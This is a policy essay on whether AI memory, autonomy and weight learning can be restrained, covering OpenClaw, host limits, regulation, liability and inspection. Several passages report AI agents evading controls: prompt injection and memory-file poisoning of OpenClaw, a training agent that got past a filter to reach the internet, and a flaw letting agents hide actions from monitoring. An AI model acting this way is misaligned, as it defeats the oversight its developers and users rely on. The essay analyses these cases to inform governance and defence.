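OpenClaw spread quickly among software developers. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by 15 February, less than three months after the first code appeared. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, or copies made to modify the code. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists variants that appeared within weeks, including PicoClaw for small devices and IronClaw for tighter security. The project was still releasing new versions in October, such as *v2026.10.1* (OpenClaw, 2026).

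Stars are a better measure of interest than of use. The Next Web gives an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies in April, or about one for every 9,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Even very popular outside software therefore reached far fewer people than a feature in a leading product. Tencent, Alibaba and other companies had already launched their own versions by March, which makes it harder to estimate how many people use the software's design.

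The reported incidents are mostly small. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that one user said OpenClaw sent hundreds of messages after getting access to iMessage. Security researchers worry more about the design. The agent can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages, so an instruction hidden in an email might lead it to pass on the owner's files. *ASTELD* (2026) adds that OpenClaw keeps passwords and access keys in unencrypted text, and that an attacker who changes a memory file can alter the agent's behaviour in every later session. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, treats the risk to companies as a question of how much access one program should have.

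Some of these problems have ordinary fixes. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, two of high severity and none critical, and the project fixed those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account. One lesson was that the software must check a long-running agent's permissions throughout a task, so that if an owner withdraws access to a folder at noon, a task that began at eleven loses that access too.

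China's government restricted OpenClaw in some places and encouraged it in others. In March 2026 state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices that either banned installing it on office computers or required approval first. The notices covered particular offices and networks, and the program itself remained available. Officials also issued guidelines telling users to grant as few permissions as possible and never to switch off the activity logs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Meanwhile a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications.

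### Restoring weight learning

OpenClaw learns only through its files. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues went further by training an agent's weights on simulated users' replies, but they needed a model whose weights they could change.

A customer who doesn't have a model's weights depends on the provider to change them. Some providers sell fine-tuning, in which the customer sends examples and the provider uses them to train a version of the model on its own computers. A customer whose software submitted a new batch every night would come close to continual learning, though each job would be separate. But the provider would see every batch, could test each new version before making it available, and could stop accepting jobs. If the provider doesn't sell fine-tuning, the customer has no ordinary way to make the model learn by updating its weights.

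Anyone with suitable computers and some skill can train an open-weight model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so fine-tuning a model of that size would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. But a user who trains an open model on each day's conversations still faces the same forgetting and loss of safety behaviour as a large company, usually with fewer people to notice it.

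### How much additions after training are worth

Davidson and colleagues also estimated how much a finished model gains from additions such as tools, better prompts and agent software. Different tests use different scales, so they converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced it. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with the addition, and a model without it would need *C*′ to reach the same score, then:

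compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

For example, GPT-3.5 with an agent program called LATS scored higher on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with a simple prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train, so adding LATS helped more than a roughly tenfold increase in training computation. But LATS uses more computation to answer. It explores up to eight steps, tries five options at each and calls the model twice per option, for a total of up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls, while a simple prompt needs one.

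| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text | Over 43 on one word-prediction test, less on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
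| Agent program (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |

Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5. A gain of 10 on programming problems doesn't make a model ten times better in general, because a browser or an agent program helps mainly with certain tasks. They took their figures from other researchers' papers, which usually present a technique where it works well, and they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The models are also old. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into newer models, so adding the same techniques from outside would probably help less today.

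Recent tests such as *AstroMemBench* and *Push Your Agent* also found large gains on tasks that depend on earlier steps or sessions, but they report these gains in percentage points, which are hard to convert into training computation.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by applying protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous, since later additions may make the model more capable. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a model without memory or autonomy should also test it with a common memory module and an agent loop attached, because many customers will use it with additions like these.

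### What a host can see and limit

A company that runs a model on its own computers receives the full text of every request, including any notes outside software inserted. It also sees which account sent the request and when, and what command the model wrote in reply. It doesn't see where the notes came from, what the customer's software does with the reply, or whether a person reads it before the software acts.

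Stored memory is especially hard for a host to refuse. A host that rejected all earlier text would also prevent follow-up questions. It could limit the length of requests, but many contracts are longer than a 2,000-token note, so a limit strict enough to exclude the note would also stop lawyers from asking about those contracts.

Autonomous use is easier to notice because it often involves more requests. A person might send dozens or hundreds a day and a coding agent thousands, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). But the number of requests measures cost, and is only a rough guide to whether anyone is supervising. If a host set a limit of 500 a day, it would stop the coding agent, but also a hospital program that sorts 3,000 letters overnight and keeps no memory of them. The limit would not affect a personal assistant that runs every half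 hour and makes 48 requests a day.

Anthropic is one host that has restricted outside agent programs such as OpenClaw. From 4 April 2026, subscribers could no longer use these programs with their flat monthly plans. Anthropic said they put "an outsized strain on our systems", according to an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. An OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing, while the most expensive affected plan cost $200 a month. Customers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for each use, and some expected their costs to rise 10 to 50 times. In May, Anthropic brought outside agents back to its paid plans with a separate monthly credit.

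Anthropic was therefore able to separate outside agents from other subscription use and charge for them, which discouraged hobbyists. It gave cost as its reason and continued to sell access to the same agents. OpenAI competed for the same customers. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised continued support for OpenClaw. In May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent. A host that refused outside agents for safety reasons would face rivals making similar offers.

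The strongest limit a host can impose is to sell only a chat window, with no access for other software. This would prevent ordinary agent loops, and users would have to paste in their own notes. It would also end most business uses of the model, including those that need neither memory nor autonomy, such as translating product descriptions or checking invoices.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
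|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Customers can add it, and the host sees the notes but can't reliably tell them from other text | Anyone can add it, and the developer sees nothing |
| Autonomy | Customers can add it, and the host can charge more, limit use or close accounts | Anyone can add it, within the limits of their hardware |
| Weight learning | Customers can add it only if the host sells training | Anyone with enough hardware and skill can add it |

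Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or monitor how people use them, even if the law imposes duties on those who modify the model. Hardware still restricts some users. A 480-billion-weight model takes up 960 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so many people rent access from a company that runs it. That company could impose the same limits as any other host, but users can choose among several companies. Some of these companies sell a service that retains no customer data, which researchers use to keep their test questions private.

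### The open-weight lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. Restrictions at the leading companies would matter for longer if the gap were many years. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

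The method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher than the older leader in at least 5% of repeated estimates. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the lag would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier.

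The true gap may be larger than Epoch's figure of four months. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

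The gap does not seem to have grown much with newer models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on a different index after 3.4 months, although the best closed model was already well ahead of both. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow.

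The lag between closed and open models hardly matters for stored memory and autonomy while leading companies sell access that other software can use, because customers can immediately add both to the newest hosted models. It matters much more for weight learning. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January and lets nobody train it. On Epoch's average, people could train an equally capable open model from about 1 May, or from 1 July on the stricter test. By then the company would probably have a better model, also frozen. The restriction would keep the most capable models from learning through use, but it would last only a few months at any given level of ability. A company's six-month pilot of a learning system might still be running when an equally capable open model appeared.

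The lag could be longer for continual learning than for general ability. Open weights let people train a model further, but they don't come with a method that keeps it from forgetting what it learned before. If a leading company found such a method and kept it secret, others would have to find it themselves, and Epoch's index doesn't measure how long that would take.

Government decisions could also change the lag. Most Chinese developers publish their weights. But China's Ministry of Commerce has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Such a limit could leave users elsewhere further behind the leading closed models, though it would not affect models they have already downloaded.

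## Whether the restraint can be enforced

A company may withhold memory, learning or autonomy by choice or because a law requires it. AI companies have set several limits on themselves since 2023, mostly after something went wrong, and loosened or lifted most of them within weeks or months. Some laws already restrict learning after release, but regulators designed the strictest ones for products that do one job.

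### How long voluntary limits have lasted

When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, it set no limit on conversation length. Users soon complained of inaccurate and rude replies (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). In response, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model, so users had to clear the context and start again. It added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

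The cap lasted about a week. After a backlash on social media, Microsoft raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By 1 June it was 30 turns per session and 300 per day. Fifty messages are 25 turns, so a 30-turn cap would have interrupted at most about 1% of the conversations in Microsoft's original data.

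In 2026 OpenAI paused staff access to a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff had seen the model behave in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. During the pause, OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. It then restored access for some staff, who had had it for several weeks by 20 July, and the model resumed working alone for long periods.

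OpenAI slowed model development again in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might have critical cyberattack abilities.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to lift the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems to look for other gaps. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* adds that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

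The pause ended on 1 October. It had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce that it had ended until 23 October, so for three weeks the public believed the pause was still in effect.

A short pause can still succeed. OpenAI had named its conditions for ending the pause in advance, and by its own account it met them. It had AI agents try to break out of its training systems, and they found weaknesses that gave limited internet access in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and kept one lasting restriction. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's most capable models will train without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. However,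 OpenAI itself set the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed.

Anthropic followed with limits of its own on 30 November. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research that makes future models more capable. No incident prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

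These autumn measures slowed training and research inside the companies, but they don't seem to have removed memory or autonomy from the products customers use. ETV Bharat reports that Meta brought its always-on assistant to smartwatches in the same month.

### Why restraint is hard to keep up alone

A simple example with two firms shows the commercial pressure. Each firm can withhold a feature, such as lasting memory, or offer it. The first number in each cell is firm A's profit and the second is firm B's.

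| | B withholds | B offers |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A offers | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

If B withholds, A earns 14 by offering the feature and 10 by withholding it. If B offers it, A earns 8 by offering and 4 by withholding. Offering pays 4 more either way, so both firms offer it and earn 8 each, though each would have earned 10 if neither had offered it.

A regulator can change this with a penalty. If a firm that breaks the rule has a chance *q* of getting caught and then pays a fine *F*, breaking the rule is unprofitable only when:

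*q* × *F* > 4

With a 50% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 8. At 10% it has to exceed 40, which is five times what a firm earns when both offer the feature. A restriction that nobody can check would therefore need an impractically large fine, which might bankrupt the firm before it paid.

Firms that compete for years can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator. Suppose each withholds the feature for as long as the other does, and values next quarter's profit at a fraction *d* of this quarter's. Withholding for good is worth 10/(1 − *d*). Releasing the feature earns 14 once and then 8 a quarter after the rival responds, which is worth 14 + 8*d*/(1 − *d*). Withholding is worth more if *d* is above two-thirds. Late disclosure weakens the arrangement by delaying the rival's response. If the rival needs two quarters to notice, *d* has to be above about 0.82. An ordinary company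 that plans years ahead would easily meet either threshold. A company that expects the next year to settle who leads the industry might not, and that belief is fairly common among AI developers.

OpenAI's account fits the example quite well. In November, the company said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster rivals.

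The example assumes that both firms would prefer that neither offered the feature. That could be true of weight learning, which is expensive to run and might damage a model's safeguards, but it is probably false for memory. If customers will pay for memory, both firms might earn 12 when both offer it, and a rule against it would then make both poorer. The regulator would have to enforce the rule against an entire industry in which no firm wanted it to succeed.

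### Medical software that may change only as planned

Medicine has some of the oldest rules on software that learns. Their main distinction, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew in a 2019 discussion paper, is between locked and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, while an adaptive one changes with use. The AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked.

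A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns, this could mean an endless series of applications. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's guidance from December 2024 asks for three things in a plan:

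- a description of each change that the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The manufacturer can make changes within the plan without a new application. A plan can include changes the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or patients.

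Suppose a program examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and finds 90% of cases. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on pictures from a new camera, but release the new version only if it still finds at least 88% of cases in a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer would need a new application to make the program look for glaucoma as well, because that would change the device's purpose.

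The FDA's approach to medical AI is close to the middle view, which permits learning within limits. The agency allows these systems to change, but requires the manufacturer to decide beforehand what may change and how to tell whether the change went well.

### Aircraft software that stays frozen

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about learning. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives guidance only for models that learn during development and are frozen when the agency approves them. EASA doesn't ban learning in operation, but a manufacturer seeking approval for a system that kept learning would have no guidance to follow, so the effect is similar to a ban for now.

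EASA treats a system's autonomy separately from whether it keeps learning. It sorts systems into three levels: those that assist a person, those that work in a team with a person, and those with advanced automation. The 2024 paper covers the first two. A navigation aid with frozen weights could therefore still fall outside the guidance because it acts with too little human involvement. Regulators in other fields could make the same distinction, since freezing a system's weights does not limit what it can do without approval.

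### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act allows high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university, to keep learning after release. But their providers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data that the system later learns from. For example, a hiring tool that rejects applicants from one district might later learn from a workforce that includes nobody from that district.

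Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must do so again after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. This provision resembles the FDA's change plan, but the Act gives less detail about what a plan must contain.

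The Act also limits autonomy by requiring that a person be able to oversee a high-risk system and intervene or stop it. The system must log events automatically, which gives investigators a record without giving the system a memory it can use.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

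General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a separate part of the Act that has applied since August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines, anything a company does to its own model after the first large training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. A business that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few would reach that threshold, since Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. Even if regulators added all of a firm's updates together, one that spent 0.5% on an update every month would need 67 updates, or more than five years, to pass one third. By then its copy of the model could behave very differently from the original.

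### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them delete their conversations, and get separate consent before using those conversations to train a model.

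ByteDance and Alibaba reacted to new rules before they took effect. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that both companies were going to switch off humanlike custom agents. A custom agent can have any character its maker thinks of, so it is hard for a company to check them all, and removing the feature may have been cheaper than supervising it.

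This is the clearest case so far of a law leading large AI companies to withdraw a popular kind of product. It worked quickly because a few companies ran the services and the government could punish them. It is weak evidence on whether a ban on memory would work, because the rules concern the relationship between a chatbot and its user. A company could comply by making its assistant less like a person while letting it keep all its notes.

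### From eye scans to general assistants

The medical rules depend on several conditions that general models don't meet. An eye-scan program has one purpose, so the FDA can tell when a change goes beyond it. The manufacturer can measure the program's accuracy against known diagnoses. It also controls every update and can't legally sell the program without authorisation.

People use a general assistant for tasks as different as finding a recipe and getting advice on a divorce, so no short list of performance thresholds can cover what it does. A change plan could require the assistant to keep refusing 98% of a set of harmful requests, but it can't cover side effects that nobody anticipated. Drift bounds have the same weakness, even for a single shared model.

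Separate copies make the problem worse, since nobody can retest each one after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that monitoring after release doesn't fully solve this, because developers adjust their monitors to the version they released. As the system changes, a monitor may miss new kinds of failure and raise false alarms about requests the system now handles well.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes certifying models continuously instead of approving them once. Regulators would see a model's behaviour as it changes, and each safety report would state how long its findings should remain valid. Auditors would need lasting access to the model's current weights, the data it learns from and the way it updates, which is much more access than most auditors have now. Such auditing might be realistic for a handful of companies with one shared model each, but not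 for a million personal copies.

Part of the medical approach could still work for narrow products. Cursor's Tab, for example, has only one job, and Cursor already measures how well Tab does it. A regulator could approve a plan in which Tab retrains every two hours as long as it introduces no more security flaws than the version that testers examined. Cursor's Composer would be harder, because it can run commands as well as suggest text. A general assistant would be harder still, although a plan could allow it to learn a user's preferred style and forbid learning from conversations about medicine or weapons. The developer would then have to show that lessons about style don't affect anything else, which nobody can yet do reliably.

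### Liability when a system changes

Under liability law, a company can release a model without prior approval but must pay for the harm it causes. Wilf-Townsend points out that this is fairly simple for frozen models, because the laboratories that know most about a model also decide how it behaves. If a model learns from each user, control moves to people who know far less and can't run safety tests, and there would be at least as many models as users.

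Wilf-Townsend discusses an insurance agent whose daily use teaches a model to discriminate, but leaves open whether the agent, the model's developer or the software company that adapted the model for insurers should pay.

The EU AI Act partly answers this if the agent uses the tool to set prices for life or health insurance, which the Act treats as high-risk. The software company would then have the duties of a provider, because it gave a general model a high-risk purpose. If it planned for the model to learn from agents, it should also have planned for feedback loops. The Act is less clear about a change that nobody planned. A person who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, but it seems odd to apply that rule to an insurance agent who changed the system only by using it every day for a year.

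Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument that someone who intentionally trains a model to break the law should bear some responsibility. But such people may be hard to find, or may own too little to pay. If a user causes $5 million of damage, owns $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the user's expected cost is only $5,000. That is a reason to make the developer pay too, at least if the developer made such training easy.

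Continual learning is also a problem for a newer approach in which the law regulates a company's safety practices as a whole instead of each model. Those practices mostly cover what happens before release. If the important changes happen later, while customers are using the model, even a careful developer may not prevent them.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. If a learning system gradually becomes dangerous and injures someone, its maker can't defend itself only by showing that the system was safe when sold. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, so it wouldn't help the insurance agent's clients.

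Liability should make developers especially cautious about weight learning, since they would have to answer for changes they can neither predict nor easily explain. A stored note is less of a problem because a court can read it. However, lawsuits are a threat only if someone can trace the harm to the change. Without a log of what a model learned, a victim may be unable to show whether the original training, the later learning or both caused the harm.

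### Limits on AI that improves AI

Since September 2026, most political proposals have concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. This overlaps only partly with learning after release. An assistant can learn a customer's filing system without helping to build a successor, and a frozen model can be very useful to researchers who are building one.

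The calls for international limits came during the UN General Assembly. On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). When a group of heads of state issued a joint call for control of the most advanced models, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute responded that companies should face pressure to limit the practice immediately (Brakel, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, 2026).

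Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that US Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violations. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control.

The companies' own leaders want slower progress but no ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that how dangerous AI is depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. He suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop the next one. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he considers stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology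 first. Critics answer that his plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes common limits that developers promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. Do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that he would base these partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next, one token at a time, the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

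perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

Outsiders could check a limit on perplexity by measuring it on an agreed text. But perplexity is a property of the model itself, so it wouldn't change if a company added a store of notes or a loop that runs the model all night. The limit would therefore restrain the underlying ability of future models but let companies give them as much memory and autonomy as they like.

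Waiting periods have a different problem with models that learn continually, because someone has to decide when a model is new. According to Oxford Martin's article, continual learning leaves no natural boundary between versions. Cursor can update Composer every five hours. A 60-day wait for each update would end the product, but if no update counted as a new model, the model could improve a great deal without ever triggering a wait. A law could use a measured gain in ability as the trigger, but developers and regulators would then argue about the measurement.

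### Checking that the weights are fixed

The requirement that weights stay fixed is the part of the policy an inspector can check most rigorously, provided the company cooperates. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If even one weight changes, the code will almost certainly be different. The inspector records the hash when testers examine the model and compares it with a new one months later. The file has to include any small trainable attachments, since a company could change those and leave the main weights alone.

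Checking only a sample of the weights wouldn't be enough. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An inspector who compared 1,000 randomly chosen weights with the originals would have about an 85% chance of missing an edit of that size (0.99984¹⁰⁰⁰).

A matching hash proves that the company still has the tested file, but not that customers are using it. The inspector could send questions through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those of the tested copy. Small differences in calculation between computers can change a few words, so the comparison has to allow for some mismatch, and a minor change to the weights could go undetected. More reliable checks would need access to the servers that handle customers' requests.

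Watching for large training runs would miss changes that need little computing power. At the University of Illinois, a 27-billion-weight model edited itself in a few hours on one graphics chip. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, so the method is unreliable. Even so, the researchers want a person to approve every model that results from such an edit, which no inspector could enforce for a model that anyone can download.

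### Checking for memory

An inspector can test for hidden memory by telling the assistant a random phrase in one session, then trying to get it to repeat the phrase in another session from the same account. If the phrase would resurface in only 5% of attempts, 60 attempts would detect the memory about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The inspector should wait a few days between the sessions, because products such as ChatGPT can create memories in the background.

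This test can prove that a system remembers, but it can't rule memory out, because the assistant might keep a general impression of the user, such as that she is easily flattered, without ever repeating a phrase. The inspector would also need to find out whether later sessions or the next model's training can draw on the company's stored conversations.

None of this would tell the inspector anything about notes that customers keep on their own computers and paste back in.

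### Checking autonomy, and software that others run

The inspector can test a company's own products by giving an agent a task that includes a step needing approval, such as a payment to a test account, and checking whether the agent stops before that step. She can also read the approval records, which show that somebody clicked a button but not that the person understood the request. If one employee approved 600 actions in an hour, or one every six seconds, the approval was probably a formality.

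Limits inside a laboratory need testing by people trying to defeat them. METR and Redwood Research did this at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies and giving them access like an employee's. These evaluators could find weaknesses and, if allowed to return, check the repairs.

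Scaffolds that other people run are the hardest to inspect, because even the model's host can't tell whether a person approves each action. A regulator can deal with this at large workplaces, for example by requiring a bank to list the agent programs on its computers, log what they do and show the records to an inspector, much as Chinese state banks had to ask permission before installing OpenClaw. But a household that runs a downloaded model on its own computer sends no requests to a host and keeps no records for anyone, so an inspector would have to search the house.
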